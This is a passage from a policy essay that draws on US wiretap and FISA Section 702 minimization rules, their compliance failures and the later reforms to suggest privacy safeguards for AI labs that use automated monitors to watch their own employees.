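| Los Angeles, no. 10 | 232 | 23,979 | 1% | Homicide investigation continues |
| Los Angeles, no. 13 | 2,479 | 39,864 | 3% | About 324 lb of methamphetamine and $60,000 seized |
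| Alameda, no. 1 | 104 | 1,611 | 2% | Two homicide suspects arrested |

A wiretap can be useful even when little of what police intercept is incriminating. In the Alameda case, 98% of what police intercepted was not incriminating, but the rest helped them arrest two suspects in an unsolved homicide. The incriminating share also does not measure how well police minimized, because a conversation can be relevant without being incriminating. A lab should expect a much lower share than in any of these wiretaps, because its monitor would not start from a suspect.

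The judiciary must report to Congress every year on the number and nature of wiretaps, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). For 2025, however, courts reported 329 wiretaps for which prosecutors had sent in no data, and Zuckerman Spaeder notes that prosecutors do not all interpret the reporting forms the same way. A lab could publish similar totals for its staff, such as how many messages human reviewers read and how many revealed a real threat, without naming anyone.

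### Which limits are about privacy?

Some of Title III's limits would make sense even if police had an unlimited number of officers to listen. Police must name a crime and a phone line because suspicion of one offence does not justify examining a person's whole life. They must try ordinary methods first because a wiretap also exposes everyone who calls the suspect. The limits on disclosure and the duty to give notice exist for similar reasons.

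Other features of the system exist because human attention is scarce. Police may postpone minimization when they have no interpreter, but a lab whose software understands the language would have no reason to wait. Agents may also listen to everything at first while they learn a suspect's habits. A lab that gives its human reviewers a similar learning period should set an end date for it, which the agents in *Scott* never did.

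Spot-checking is meant to protect privacy. Officers listen to samples, with pauses between them, because they can't tell whether a conversation is relevant without hearing some of it, and can't forget what they have heard. This leaves open whether software could do the checking without the same intrusion. The thirty-day limit also exists partly to protect privacy, since police must justify a long intrusion again. A lab that monitors continuously could keep that benefit by requiring approval from someone outside the security team every few months for the monitoring to continue.

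Cost may limit wiretapping more than any rule does. Title III sets no maximum number of wiretaps, yet courts reported authorising only 1,735 in 2025. The average wiretap cost $92,963, which discourages police from using one on a weak suspicion. Encryption also protects some conversations. Police encountered it in 525 of the wiretaps reported that year and could not decipher the messages in 486 of them. Cost would not restrain an AI monitor in the same way, and a lab can often record what its staff type before it is encrypted. A lab that wants some conversations to stay unread will therefore need a written rule against reading them.

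## How do foreign intelligence rules limit what is kept, searched and shared?

Police on a wiretap can often tell within a minute whether a call concerns the crime. Intelligence analysts find it harder to judge what is relevant, because they may not know what they are looking for. A foreign official's email about a colleague's new job, for example, may seem trivial until the colleague turns up at a weapons factory a year later. An email also arrives complete, so analysts can't spot-check it as police would a call. FISA therefore lets agencies collect more than they need, and protects people mainly by limiting how the information is kept, searched and shared.

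These later limits matter most under Section 702, because no judge has to approve each target. For an ordinary FISA order, the government must show a judge probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power, such as a government or a terrorist group, or works for one. Under Section 702, the FISA court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then choose the targets, who must be foreigners outside the United States. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

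### The definition of minimization

FISA's definition of minimization procedures, in section 1801(h) of Title 50, restricts the sharing of Americans' private information more strictly than its collection or retention. Agencies must "minimize" what they collect and keep but "prohibit" dissemination. The government's need for foreign intelligence limits both duties, in addition to the exceptions for necessary names and evidence of a crime.

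FISA sets a higher standard for what counts as foreign intelligence when the information is about an American. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the United States' ability to protect itself against threats such as attack, sabotage or terrorism, while information about an American must be "necessary to" that ability. The court applies the looser test to the choice of targets, all of whom are foreigners, and the stricter one when agencies search the collected data for information about an American or share such information.

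In February 2025, the court ruled on a government plan to collect intelligence on the international drug trade. Targets did not need a link to a foreign government or terrorist group, and the court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence. It held that parts of the proposed rules for searching and sharing were inadequate, although it had approved similar rules for other targets. Safeguards that work for a narrow purpose can therefore be inadequate for a broad one. A lab that extended its monitor from theft of model weights to leaks of any kind would also have to reconsider its rules.

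The definition protects only "United States persons", chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents. A lab that copied this limit would leave every researcher on a temporary visa unprotected. It would have no good reason to do so, because FISA exists to let the government spy on foreigners, while the lab hired these researchers as colleagues.

### Following one email

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is targeting a man abroad who buys parts for another country's missile programme. He emails Laura, an American engineer in Ohio, to ask for a high-pressure valve. She replies that the valve needs an export licence and apologises for the late reply, explaining that her son has been in a psychiatric hospital.

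The latest published rules for handling her reply date from March 2025, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) released them that September. The FISA court found them "very similar" to the 2024 rules. None of the changes the court describes affects the NSA's deadlines, which appear in its *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024).

#### Collection

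Before collecting the buyer's messages, an NSA analyst must explain in writing why the buyer is likely to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. The analyst then selects the buyer's email address, and the email provider must hand over the messages to and from it, including Laura's reply. Collecting her reply is called incidental collection, and the NSA doesn't need a warrant for it.

The NSA could not have selected Laura's address, because she is an American. It also could not target the buyer as a pretext for reading her mail. If she mentioned the buyer's address in an email to a neighbour, the NSA could not collect that email, and if it did so by mistake, it would have to destroy the email once it noticed. The Justice Department reviews every choice of target, but only after the NSA has made it.

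The NSA must also correct mistakes in choosing targets. Once the Justice Department questions a choice, the NSA has ten business days to start finding the affected messages and 90 days to finish restricting their use. If the choice was improper, it has another 30 days to destroy the messages and to revise or recall any reports that used them. A lab could adopt a similar rule that requires it, after a false alarm, to delete the alert and tell everyone who heard the accusation that it was wrong.

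#### Storage as raw data

Laura's reply arrives as raw data, which means nobody has yet assessed whether it contains foreign intelligence. It stays raw even after someone translates it word for word. The NSA must label such messages and keep them in authorised databases that generally only trained staff can open. It may give raw messages to the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, each of which follows its own court-approved procedures. With some exceptions, the FBI can take in messages only if the target is relevant to an open, full national security investigation.

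Software may sort and label raw messages, which the NSA calls processing. But this definition excludes software that produces information and uses it for investigative or preventive purposes, even if no person looks at the messages. An AI monitor that flags employees would therefore do more than processing as the NSA defines it.

#### Deletion

The NSA must destroy information about an American as soon as it can identify it as clearly irrelevant, which in practice requires a person or program to examine the message first. If nobody opens an American's email, the NSA can keep it for five years after the court's approval expires. An email collected in late March 2025, at the start of a one-year approval, could remain in the NSA's databases until about March 2031.

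The five-year limit has exceptions. A senior NSA official can extend it in writing for a specific category of messages, and the Justice Department must then tell the court. The Justice Department can also have the NSA preserve messages for a lawsuit. Encrypting messages purely for privacy may reduce that privacy, because the NSA can keep encrypted messages longer. If Laura had encrypted her reply, the NSA could keep it for as long as it was useful for codebreaking, and then for five years after decrypting it.

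If an analyst reads the email and decides that the remark about the export licence is foreign intelligence, the NSA can keep it longer. The sentence about her son has no such value. The FBI's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) require staff to remove or disguise such information before they use the message for further investigation, but not while it stays in the FBI's storage systems. They also require particular care with sensitive subjects, including medical and psychiatric matters, religion, politics, contact with the press and sexual life. Staff may still use sensitive information if it qualifies as foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

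Another weakness of the FBI's rules is that they let an authorised employee reread a raw message for foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime even if a colleague has already read it and found neither. This makes sense for intelligence work, because the meaning of a message can change as analysts learn more, but it means that Laura's messages can be reviewed again after she has been cleared.

### Searching for an American

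An analyst who reads Laura's email while investigating the buyer learns about one exchange. An FBI agent who searches the database for Laura's address is investigating Laura, even though the government has collected nothing new. The search returns that email and any others she exchanged with targets whose messages the FBI holds.

A search of Section 702 data must generally be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Each agency must also record every search term associated with an American. Agencies don't need a judge's approval before searching with such a term, and the main dispute about Section 702 is whether they should.

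#### *United States v. Hasbajrami*

The authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the government disclosed after the sentencing that some of its evidence came from warrantless collection under Section 702. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to suppress the evidence. He then pleaded guilty again, keeping his right to appeal that refusal.

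In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that agencies may collect an American's emails without a warrant while lawfully targeting a foreigner abroad. But it treated a later search of the collected emails for information about the American as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. The court reasoned partly by analogy with mobile phones, which police may seize when they arrest someone but generally need a warrant to search.

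The judges also worried about the size of the database. If agents could search it at will, they could look up any American without a reason to suspect that person or to expect the database to hold anything about them. The judges thought it mattered who was searching which database. An FBI agent who looks through the bureau's own files is doing something close to ordinary police work, but the judges were less sure about an agent who searches a much larger collection that other agencies built for foreign intelligence. A lab's security team would face a similar question if it moved from searching its own case files to searching everything employees had ever written.

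The appeals court knew too little about the searches to decide whether they were lawful, so it sent the case back. In early 2025 the district court held that a search for an American presumptively requires a warrant. It considered an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies when getting a warrant would hinder urgent national security work. But the searches had taken place over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated the government's aims. Hasbajrami still lost because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith, so the court allowed the evidence. His second appeal was pending in March 2026.

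This was the first court to require a warrant for these searches. The FISA court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, and it still approves procedures that don't require one. The courts disagree about whether lawful collection is enough to make later searches lawful. If it is, Laura lost her protection when she wrote to the buyer, even though she didn't know he was a target.

The government's best practical argument against requiring a warrant is that agencies would often lack the evidence to get one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that agencies often search for information about an American as the first step in assessing a threat, before they have probable cause. A faster court would not help, because it still couldn't issue a warrant without probable cause. A court could apply a lower standard, but critics of warrantless searches would probably not accept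 that as a substitute.

#### The 2024 reforms

Congress chose a weaker safeguard in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for stricter limits, FBI staff must record their reasons for searching for an American and get approval from a supervisor or attorney, and the Justice Department audits the searches. Congress waived prior approval for threats to life. It also barred the FBI from searching solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The FBI already had an internal approval process, but Congress put it into law, so the bureau could no longer abandon it on its own.

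The FISA court normally hears only from the government. According to a staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the 2024 law requires the court to appoint outside lawyers, known as amici curiae, for each annual review. Two took part in the 2025 review and told the court that the few changes to the rules raised no concerns under the statute.

To get prior approval, an agent explains the search to a colleague instead of persuading someone outside the agency, as a warrant would require. A supervisor who wants the case solved has less reason than an outsider to refuse. A written reason still helps, because an auditor can later compare it with what the agent knew at the time.

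These rules apply only when the search term identifies an American. OpenAI's security team reportedly searches for leakers using the text of a news article, which doesn't name a suspect. A lab that copied the 2024 reforms word for word would therefore not require prior approval for that kind of search, although such a search can expose far more people than a search for one employee.

### What leaves the agency

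#### Masking

If the NSA reports on the buyer's attempt to get a valve, it will normally mask Laura's identity, for example by writing that "a U.S. person" told him about the export licence. Under the NSA's rules, the substitute must prevent readers from reasonably connecting the information with an identifiable person. Replacing Laura's name would not be enough if the report also described her as the only valve engineer at a named company in Ohio.

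The NSA may reveal Laura's name only to someone who needs it for official duties, and only if one of several other conditions applies. For instance, she may have consented, or her identity may be necessary to understand the intelligence. Other conditions cover people who may be foreign agents, terrorists or targets of a foreign intelligence service. The last of these can help Laura, since the FBI can't warn her that a foreign government is trying to recruit her without knowing who she is.

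Before the NSA can name someone on the ground that they may have leaked classified information, the agency that produced the information must certify that it was properly classified. A lab could similarly keep a suspect's name hidden from everyone until someone outside the investigation confirms that the leaked material deserved protection. This would help when an executive is angry about an embarrassing article that contains no real secrets.

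These rules do not require the NSA to mask the buyer's identity. It may keep and share information about foreigners in any form that other laws and policies allow.

#### Messages with lawyers

Now suppose the buyer writes to an American lawyer. NSA staff must destroy the message if they recognise it as one between lawyer and client and find no foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime in it, even if it isn't privileged. If they find either, they must take the message to the NSA's own lawyers. The NSA must segregate privileged information about a criminal charge in the United States, which helps keep a defendant's legal strategy from prosecutors.

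The NSA may still share some privileged information for intelligence purposes. It must record each time it does so and warn recipients that they can't use the material in court without the Attorney General's approval. In 2025 the government extended each agency's rules to cover expert witnesses hired by a defence team, the FISA court notes. The protection depends on a reader realising who the correspondents are, which usually happens after the reader has seen part of the message.

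#### Evidence of a crime

Suppose instead that Laura tells the buyer she has been hiding income from the tax authorities. This has nothing to do with missiles, but the NSA may keep the message and pass it to law enforcement with her name. FISA's exception covers evidence of any past, ongoing or imminent crime, not only serious ones. If the message has no intelligence value, the FBI may keep and share it only for law enforcement purposes. The FBI must also keep material that appears to help a defendant.

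Together with the 2024 reforms, this means an FBI agent generally can't search the database just to find out whether Laura cheats on her taxes, but can act on evidence that she does after coming across it in a legitimate search. The rule makes sense if the concern is agents searching for offences they have no reason to suspect. It offers less protection to someone whose messages the government arguably should never have held. Under Title III, by comparison, prosecutors need a judge's further approval to use evidence of an unrelated crime at trial.

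The government must notify people before using evidence from FISA surveillance against them in court. Without a prosecution, Laura would probably never learn that the NSA had her email.

### Section 702 has lapsed, but collection continues

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when an automatic repeal took effect, but surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force under the transition rules until they expire, and that the FISA court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March 2026. Providers must still hand over messages, the court still oversees the programme, and Section 702's limits still apply to surveillance under that approval.

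*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that, by the Brennan Center's count, the approval expires on 17 March 2027. If Congress does nothing by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause. A lab that sets an end date for its monitoring should decide in advance whether collection stops that day and what happens to the messages it already holds.

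As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not renewed Section 702. Supporters hope to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. They want to act before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme, takes over (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). On 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include a renewal. Demand Progress and 26 other groups signed a letter opposing this use of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). They want a full debate and a warrant requirement.

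The opinion behind the current approval is still secret. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the court issued it on 17 March and that it describes serious abuses. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain it. Until the government publishes the opinion, the public can't tell how much the current rules differ from those of 2025.

### Title III and FISA at each stage

A lab could take its collection rules from one of the two statutes and its search rules from the other.

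| Stage | Title III | FISA, under Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A judge approves each wiretap on probable cause | The FISA court approves general procedures for up to a year, and agencies choose the targets |
| Collection | Officers try to stop listening to irrelevant calls | Providers hand over a target's messages, relevant or not |
| Retention | Whoever holds the sealed recordings keeps them for ten years | The NSA generally deletes raw messages within five years of the approval's expiry |
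| Query | No separate rule for searching recordings | Searches must generally be likely to find foreign intelligence, and the FBI needs prior approval to search for an American |
| Disclosure | Officers share with investigators whose duties call for it | Agencies mask Americans' names unless an exception applies, and may share evidence of any crime |
| Notice | The judge notifies the people named in the order, usually within ninety days of the wiretap's end | The government notifies people only if it plans to use the evidence against them |

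## Where did these rules fail, and what fixed them?

US intelligence agencies have broken their minimization rules many times, sometimes on a very large scale. The public knows this because the agencies must report violations to the FISA court, and the government has declassified many of the court's opinions. In some cases, software collected or searched more than officials had told the court. In others, employees looked up people they knew. FBI staff committed the most violations by searching for Americans without a good enough reason, often without realising that they were searching Section 702 data.

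### Software that did more than the court knew

From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The FISA court let analysts search them only for numbers that they had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. But NSA software also checked each day's new records against an alert list of phone numbers. In January 2009 the government told the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the court's standard, although it had previously said they all did. In March, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

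Part of the problem was that no single person at the NSA understood the whole system. The people who described it to the court did not know exactly what the engineers had built. For about six months, the court made the NSA ask permission for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies.

Another technical surprise concerned upstream collection, in which the NSA takes messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. Messages sometimes travel in bundles, and the NSA could collect a whole bundle if one email in it mentioned a target's address, even if the others had nothing to do with the target (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019, *Summary*). In October 2011 Judge John Bates estimated that the NSA was collecting as many as 56,000 messages a year between people all inside the United States. He ruled that the NSA's minimization procedures were inadequate. The NSA agreed to isolate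 the riskiest bundles and delete them sooner, and its rules prohibited analysts from searching upstream data for Americans.

This repair also failed. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had broken the search ban more often than it had reported. The NSA then stopped collecting messages that merely mention a target, and destroyed the upstream internet data it had already gathered. Congress prohibited this kind of collection in 2024, and it has not resumed, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Analysts can't misuse messages that the NSA never collects, so this fix didn't depend on every analyst following a rule every time, as the search ban had.

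Software errors can also cause violations of a retention rule without anyone noticing. A coding error in a November 2020 FBI software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion. The FBI kept 72,391,011 items for too long, some from Section 702 and some from ordinary FISA surveillance. Staff opened 130,514 items after their deletion dates, and the FBI shared information from overdue items 193 times. It has since deleted all the overdue items except 380, which it was keeping for lawsuits or until it could recall the reports that used them.

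A second FBI feature automatically marked some messages as empty to help staff manage their work. The deletion software treated any mark as a sign that someone had reviewed the message, which allowed the FBI to keep it for longer. Some of the "empty" messages contained information. The court thought the harm to privacy was probably small, but the FBI couldn't determine how many messages it had kept this way because it couldn't tell automatic marks from those made by staff.

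The same opinion covers the agencies' monitoring of their own employees' computer activity, the closest government parallel to what AI labs are doing. This monitoring can copy intercepted messages that an employee is reading, so anyone with access to the monitoring records may need training in the Section 702 rules. The FBI had not recently enforced that training requirement. It had not found any intercepted messages in its monitoring records, although it thought some were probably there. A lab's monitor could similarly copy a confidential file from a restricted system into a log that more people can read.

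### Staff who looked up people they knew

Deliberate misuse appears to be much rarer, though it is harder to detect. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about twelve confirmed cases of intentional misuse since 2003. Many involved staff spying on current or former partners.

A member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. A review of the search logs caught him four days later. A civilian employee listened to foreign women's calls without a legitimate reason for about five years. The NSA found out only after one of the women, with whom he was in a relationship, told another government employee that she suspected it. Several other cases became known because the culprits confessed, so there may well have been more than twelve.

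These cases are a good argument for having someone outside the monitoring team check its search logs regularly. Better training would have made little difference, because people who look up a former partner generally know they shouldn't.

### Careless searches at the FBI

The FBI committed far more violations, and the evidence suggests that most were careless. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account. The department's lawyers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016. Many FBI employees misunderstood the search standard, which requires specific facts to support each search, and some checked whole groups of people for anything suspicious without considering whether each person met the standard.

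The FBI's batch search tool made these mistakes worse. It let employees search for many people with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

#### The 2018 ruling

In October 2018 the FISA court held that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The court accepted the written standard, but it cited the large number of unjustified searches and found that the FBI and the Justice Department understood the standard differently.

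The court also objected that the FBI recorded all its search terms together, when the law required it to mark which ones were about Americans. The government argued that this requirement would make staff waste time researching people's nationality or avoid searching altogether. Benger and colleagues report that the court refused to let these practical objections override the statute.

Court-appointed outside lawyers also suggested requiring staff, before they read the results of a search for an American, to write down why the search was justified. The NSA and the CIA already required written explanations. The government appealed, and a higher court upheld the ruling on record-keeping without deciding whether the law also required written reasons. The government adopted that requirement anyway in 2019.

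#### The violations continued

At first, the FBI let staff choose a reason for a search from a drop-down menu. This was quick, but staff could pick a plausible reason without thinking about the search. In 2021 the court doubted that the menu produced the written statement of facts that the new rules required.

Serious violations continued in the meantime. FBI staff ran a batch search for people arrested during the civil unrest of summer 2020. They also searched for members of Congress and for suspects in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. An FBI analyst ran batch searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign because, according to an April 2022 FISA court opinion, the analyst thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough link to foreign influence.

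The most widely reported total, roughly 278,000 improper searches, also comes from that opinion. It counts searches, not Americans whose messages the FBI read. Many searches find nothing, and staff may search for the same person several times. Some employees also searched Section 702 data by accident, because the FBI's software included it by default when they searched several databases at once. The FBI had chosen this default so that staff would not miss a threat.

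The FBI's records were unreliable too. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90% of which were searches for Americans that staff had not labelled as such. The FBI also reported that over three months it ran no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity".

### Which repairs worked?

The FBI has changed its search rules and software many times since 2019. The table shows how many searches for Americans the FBI counted in each year ending in November, alongside the main changes.

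| Year | Searches for Americans | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Menu of written reasons already in place |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data left out by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; staff write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; reasons required before the search runs; lawyers approve every batch |
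| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every search for an American, with an exception for threats to life |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable new restriction |

The 2021 peak exaggerates the later fall, because batches of searches from one investigation into foreign hackers caused most of that year's increase. But there were still 86% fewer searches in 2022 than in 2020.

#### Defaults

The fix with the strongest evidence is the change to the default search setting. From summer 2021, searches left out Section 702 data unless the employee chose to include it. Searches for Americans dropped steeply in the following three months, compared with a three-month period earlier that year. The FISA court called the new default "the only apparent explanation" for the drop.

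The court may have been too confident, since the FBI also began requiring approval for large batches that June. But the default stopped searches that nobody had meant to run, without relying on staff to remember a rule. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed that it had a major effect on improper searches. Part of the drop in the table therefore reflects fewer accidental searches and doesn't show that FBI staff became more careful.

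#### Approvals

Requiring a lawyer to approve each batch of searches seems to have worked well. Reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches run between 2019 and 2021. After lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, reviewers found only two batch searches that failed the standard.

This may be largely because the FBI almost stopped using the tool. It ran 51 approved batches between March and May 2022, but only 29 in the 21 months from September 2023. If staff gave up on batches they couldn't justify, the rule worked as intended. They may also have given up on some useful batches to avoid the paperwork, but we can't tell from the figures how often.

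Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, personally reviewed requests to search for politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects. He said he had refused several, in some cases because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The FBI can't confirm the number because it records only the requests it approves. A lab that requires approval for searches should also record refusals, since they are the best evidence that the approver doesn't simply approve every request.

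Approval also can't prevent mistakes made afterwards. In the year after the 2024 law took effect, reviewers found that 68 of about 9,089 searches for Americans had failed the standard. In 37 of these, the employee had mistyped the search term, which can expose a stranger's messages. Another 13 mostly involved employees forgetting to apply limits that a lawyer had approved. Only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The FBI could prevent many of the typing errors and forgotten limits by having its software copy the approved search directly from the form, but witnesses said its main system was too old for that.

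#### Written reasons

The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, after staff were required to explain their searches in their own words. It was below 1% in the year after the 2024 law. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought writing a reason probably helped by making staff think before searching, but it did not try to measure the effect of each change separately.

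The improvement was also less steady than these figures suggest. The court's summaries of different sets of reviews give failure rates of 1.8% in April 2023, 4.2% in April 2024 and 0.9% in March 2025. One FBI division in the last set had a rate of 11.6%. A few employees who misunderstand the rules can raise the average considerably.

Until September 2023, FBI staff could run a search first and explain it before opening the results, and some found ways to read the results without explaining anything. The FBI fixed this by requiring staff to explain a search before running it.

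#### The cost of caution

Some FBI and Justice Department officials worry that staff now search too little and could miss a threat. They blame the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some employees call "FISA jail". None of the employees the inspector general interviewed admitted to being reluctant to search, but several said their colleagues were.

The penalties have been mild so far. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases and found six employees negligent. It suspended their access and gave them more training. It referred only one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

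Many searches also turn up nothing, which makes the paperwork seem less worthwhile. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 28% of searches for Americans returned any Section 702 information in 2025, down from 38% the year before. This low share makes it hard to argue that the FBI lost a great deal when it stopped running hundreds of thousands of searches. It doesn't show that the searches were improper, since a search can reasonably be used to rule something out.

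#### The inspector general's verdict

In October 2025 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI had implemented all the search reforms in the 2024 law and no longer appeared to be running improper searches for Americans on a wide scale. The office declined to say the problem was over, because it had examined only one year. It also relied on the judgments of the department's lawyers and did not review individual searches itself.

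The report gives reasons to doubt that the improvement will last. The FBI's internal audit office had three employees and three contractors reviewing its national security work, and more than a dozen vacancies. In 2025 the FBI eliminated the senior post that had led the office. Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was also set to end by April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the department's lawyers continue these audits anyway, because the lawyers are independent of the FBI and have more experience.

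### The filter tool

The reforms covered only what the FBI's software classified as a search. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a feature that let staff find an American's messages without running such a search.

The FBI had a tool called the "Advanced Filter Function". Suppose an agent was reviewing the messages of the foreign buyer who had emailed Laura, the engineer in Ohio, about a valve. The tool could list everyone who had communicated with the buyer and show how often each person appeared. The agent could select Laura from the list and read her messages without the written reason and lawyer's approval required to type her email address into the search box. The system didn't record the selection as a search.

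The Justice Department's lawyers told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about the tool and investigated. In February 2025 they reported that selecting a person was a new search, not just a way of sorting earlier results. The FBI switched the tool off at the lawyers' direction. The lawyers thought most of these searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one only narrowed a search that an employee had already run. But the court noted that they had no historical data to check this against.

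That reassurance is fairly weak. A good reason to read the buyer's messages may not justify picking out Laura's. The searches for Americans probably also broke the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping, whatever the agent's motive. The lawyers found no sign that staff had used the tool to look for journalists or politicians, but without records they were unlikely to find any.

The way such features are discovered is also worrying. The Justice Department's lawyers can't use the FBI's system, and have sometimes found problems by watching FBI staff use it during visits and training sessions. Auditors working from the search log would not have found the filter, because the log didn't record its searches.

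Later in 2025 the FBI rebuilt the tool so it recorded each selection as a search and prompted users with the usual questions. The Justice Department decided the new version complied with the rules, and the FBI switched it back on.

#### The March 2026 ruling

The FISA court apparently found that the problem went further. In a secret opinion of 17 March 2026, it raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to an unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. The New York Times reported that the agencies would have to redesign these tools. The judge reportedly reasoned that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American amounts to searching for that American. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm those details.

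The government's talking points said, more mildly, that the proposed approach to certain technical features "could present deficiencies", and that the government had until 16 April to appeal or correct them. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing press reports, says that the FBI had been using another filter like the one it shut down, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA had similar tools.

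The reported ruling makes more sense to me than the narrower view, though there is a reasonable case for treating a filter differently from a search. An analyst who may read all of the buyer's messages could find Laura's by scrolling, so a filter only saves time. But saving time matters if the buyer has sent 20,000 messages, because few analysts would read them all to find out what one American had said, while anyone can choose a name from a list.

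The public can't check any of this against the ruling. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the law gave the government 180 days to publish the ruling, a deadline that passed on 13 September. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says that Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, along with the names of the officials responsible for the delay. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The ruling was still secret on 25 November, the day after EPIC sued for its release.

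### Does the system work now?

The government's best-known evidence is the 98.9% compliance rate in the FBI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet dated 19 March, two days after the secret ruling. The rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans and that the Justice Department then reviewed. It leaves out any search that staff labelled wrongly or that the software never logged.

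Leaving out unlogged searches can make a compliance rate look much higher than it is. If an agency logged 1,000 searches and 11 of them broke the rules, its compliance rate would be 98.9%. If its staff also ran 500 unlogged searches through a filter that skipped the required approval, 511 of the 1,500 searches would have broken the rules, and the true rate would be about 66%. Nobody knows how many searches FBI staff ran through the filter, so nobody can calculate the FBI's true compliance rate.

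Wrong labels are probably a smaller problem, because reviewers can look for them. Reviewers sampled searches that FBI staff had labelled as not being about Americans and found that 66 of them, or about 0.6%, were. One employee using outdated guidance accounted for 37 of the 66.

The government's case also has support from the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, who concluded in April 2026 that the reforms appeared to be working. They noted that each FBI search for an American now gets one review beforehand and two afterwards, and that the FBI had reported no improper searches solely for evidence of a crime since the 2024 law. They also credited searches for Americans with helping to stop threats to people's lives and to critical infrastructure. The board lacked enough members to vote on the report, so it represents only the staff's view.

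According to the same report, the FBI's searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. This doesn't prove abuse, since a foreign government may well target such people. But these searches would be the most useful ones to an administration that wanted to spy on its critics, so the increase needs an explanation.

The Brennan Center replies that the government can't rely on either the fall in searches or the high compliance rate, because both leave out the filter searches. It argues that the FBI and the Justice Department have shown they can't police themselves.

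The critics are right about the missing searches, but the filter doesn't explain all the progress. The FBI replaced a default that caused accidental searches, and lawyers now stop or discourage the huge batch searches that once produced thousands of violations. These changes very likely protected many Americans. The evidence is much weaker for the government's broader claim that FBI staff now almost always follow the rules when they look at an American's messages.

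The Brennan Center's proposed warrant requirement would apply whenever agencies access Americans' messages, so it would cover any tool that opens them. A rule that applied only to "searches" would not have covered the filter for as long as the FBI didn't consider it a search. Even under an access rule, the software would have to identify which messages belong to Americans and record when someone opens them.

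## Does it matter if software, not a person, reads the messages?

An AI monitor could read every message in a lab and show people almost none of them. Some lawyers and officials have argued that this doesn't invade anyone's privacy, because only a human reader can intrude. Others think machine reading is an intrusion in itself. In practice, how much machine reading matters depends largely on what the software keeps, what it reports and what happens to people as a result.

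### The view that only people can intrude

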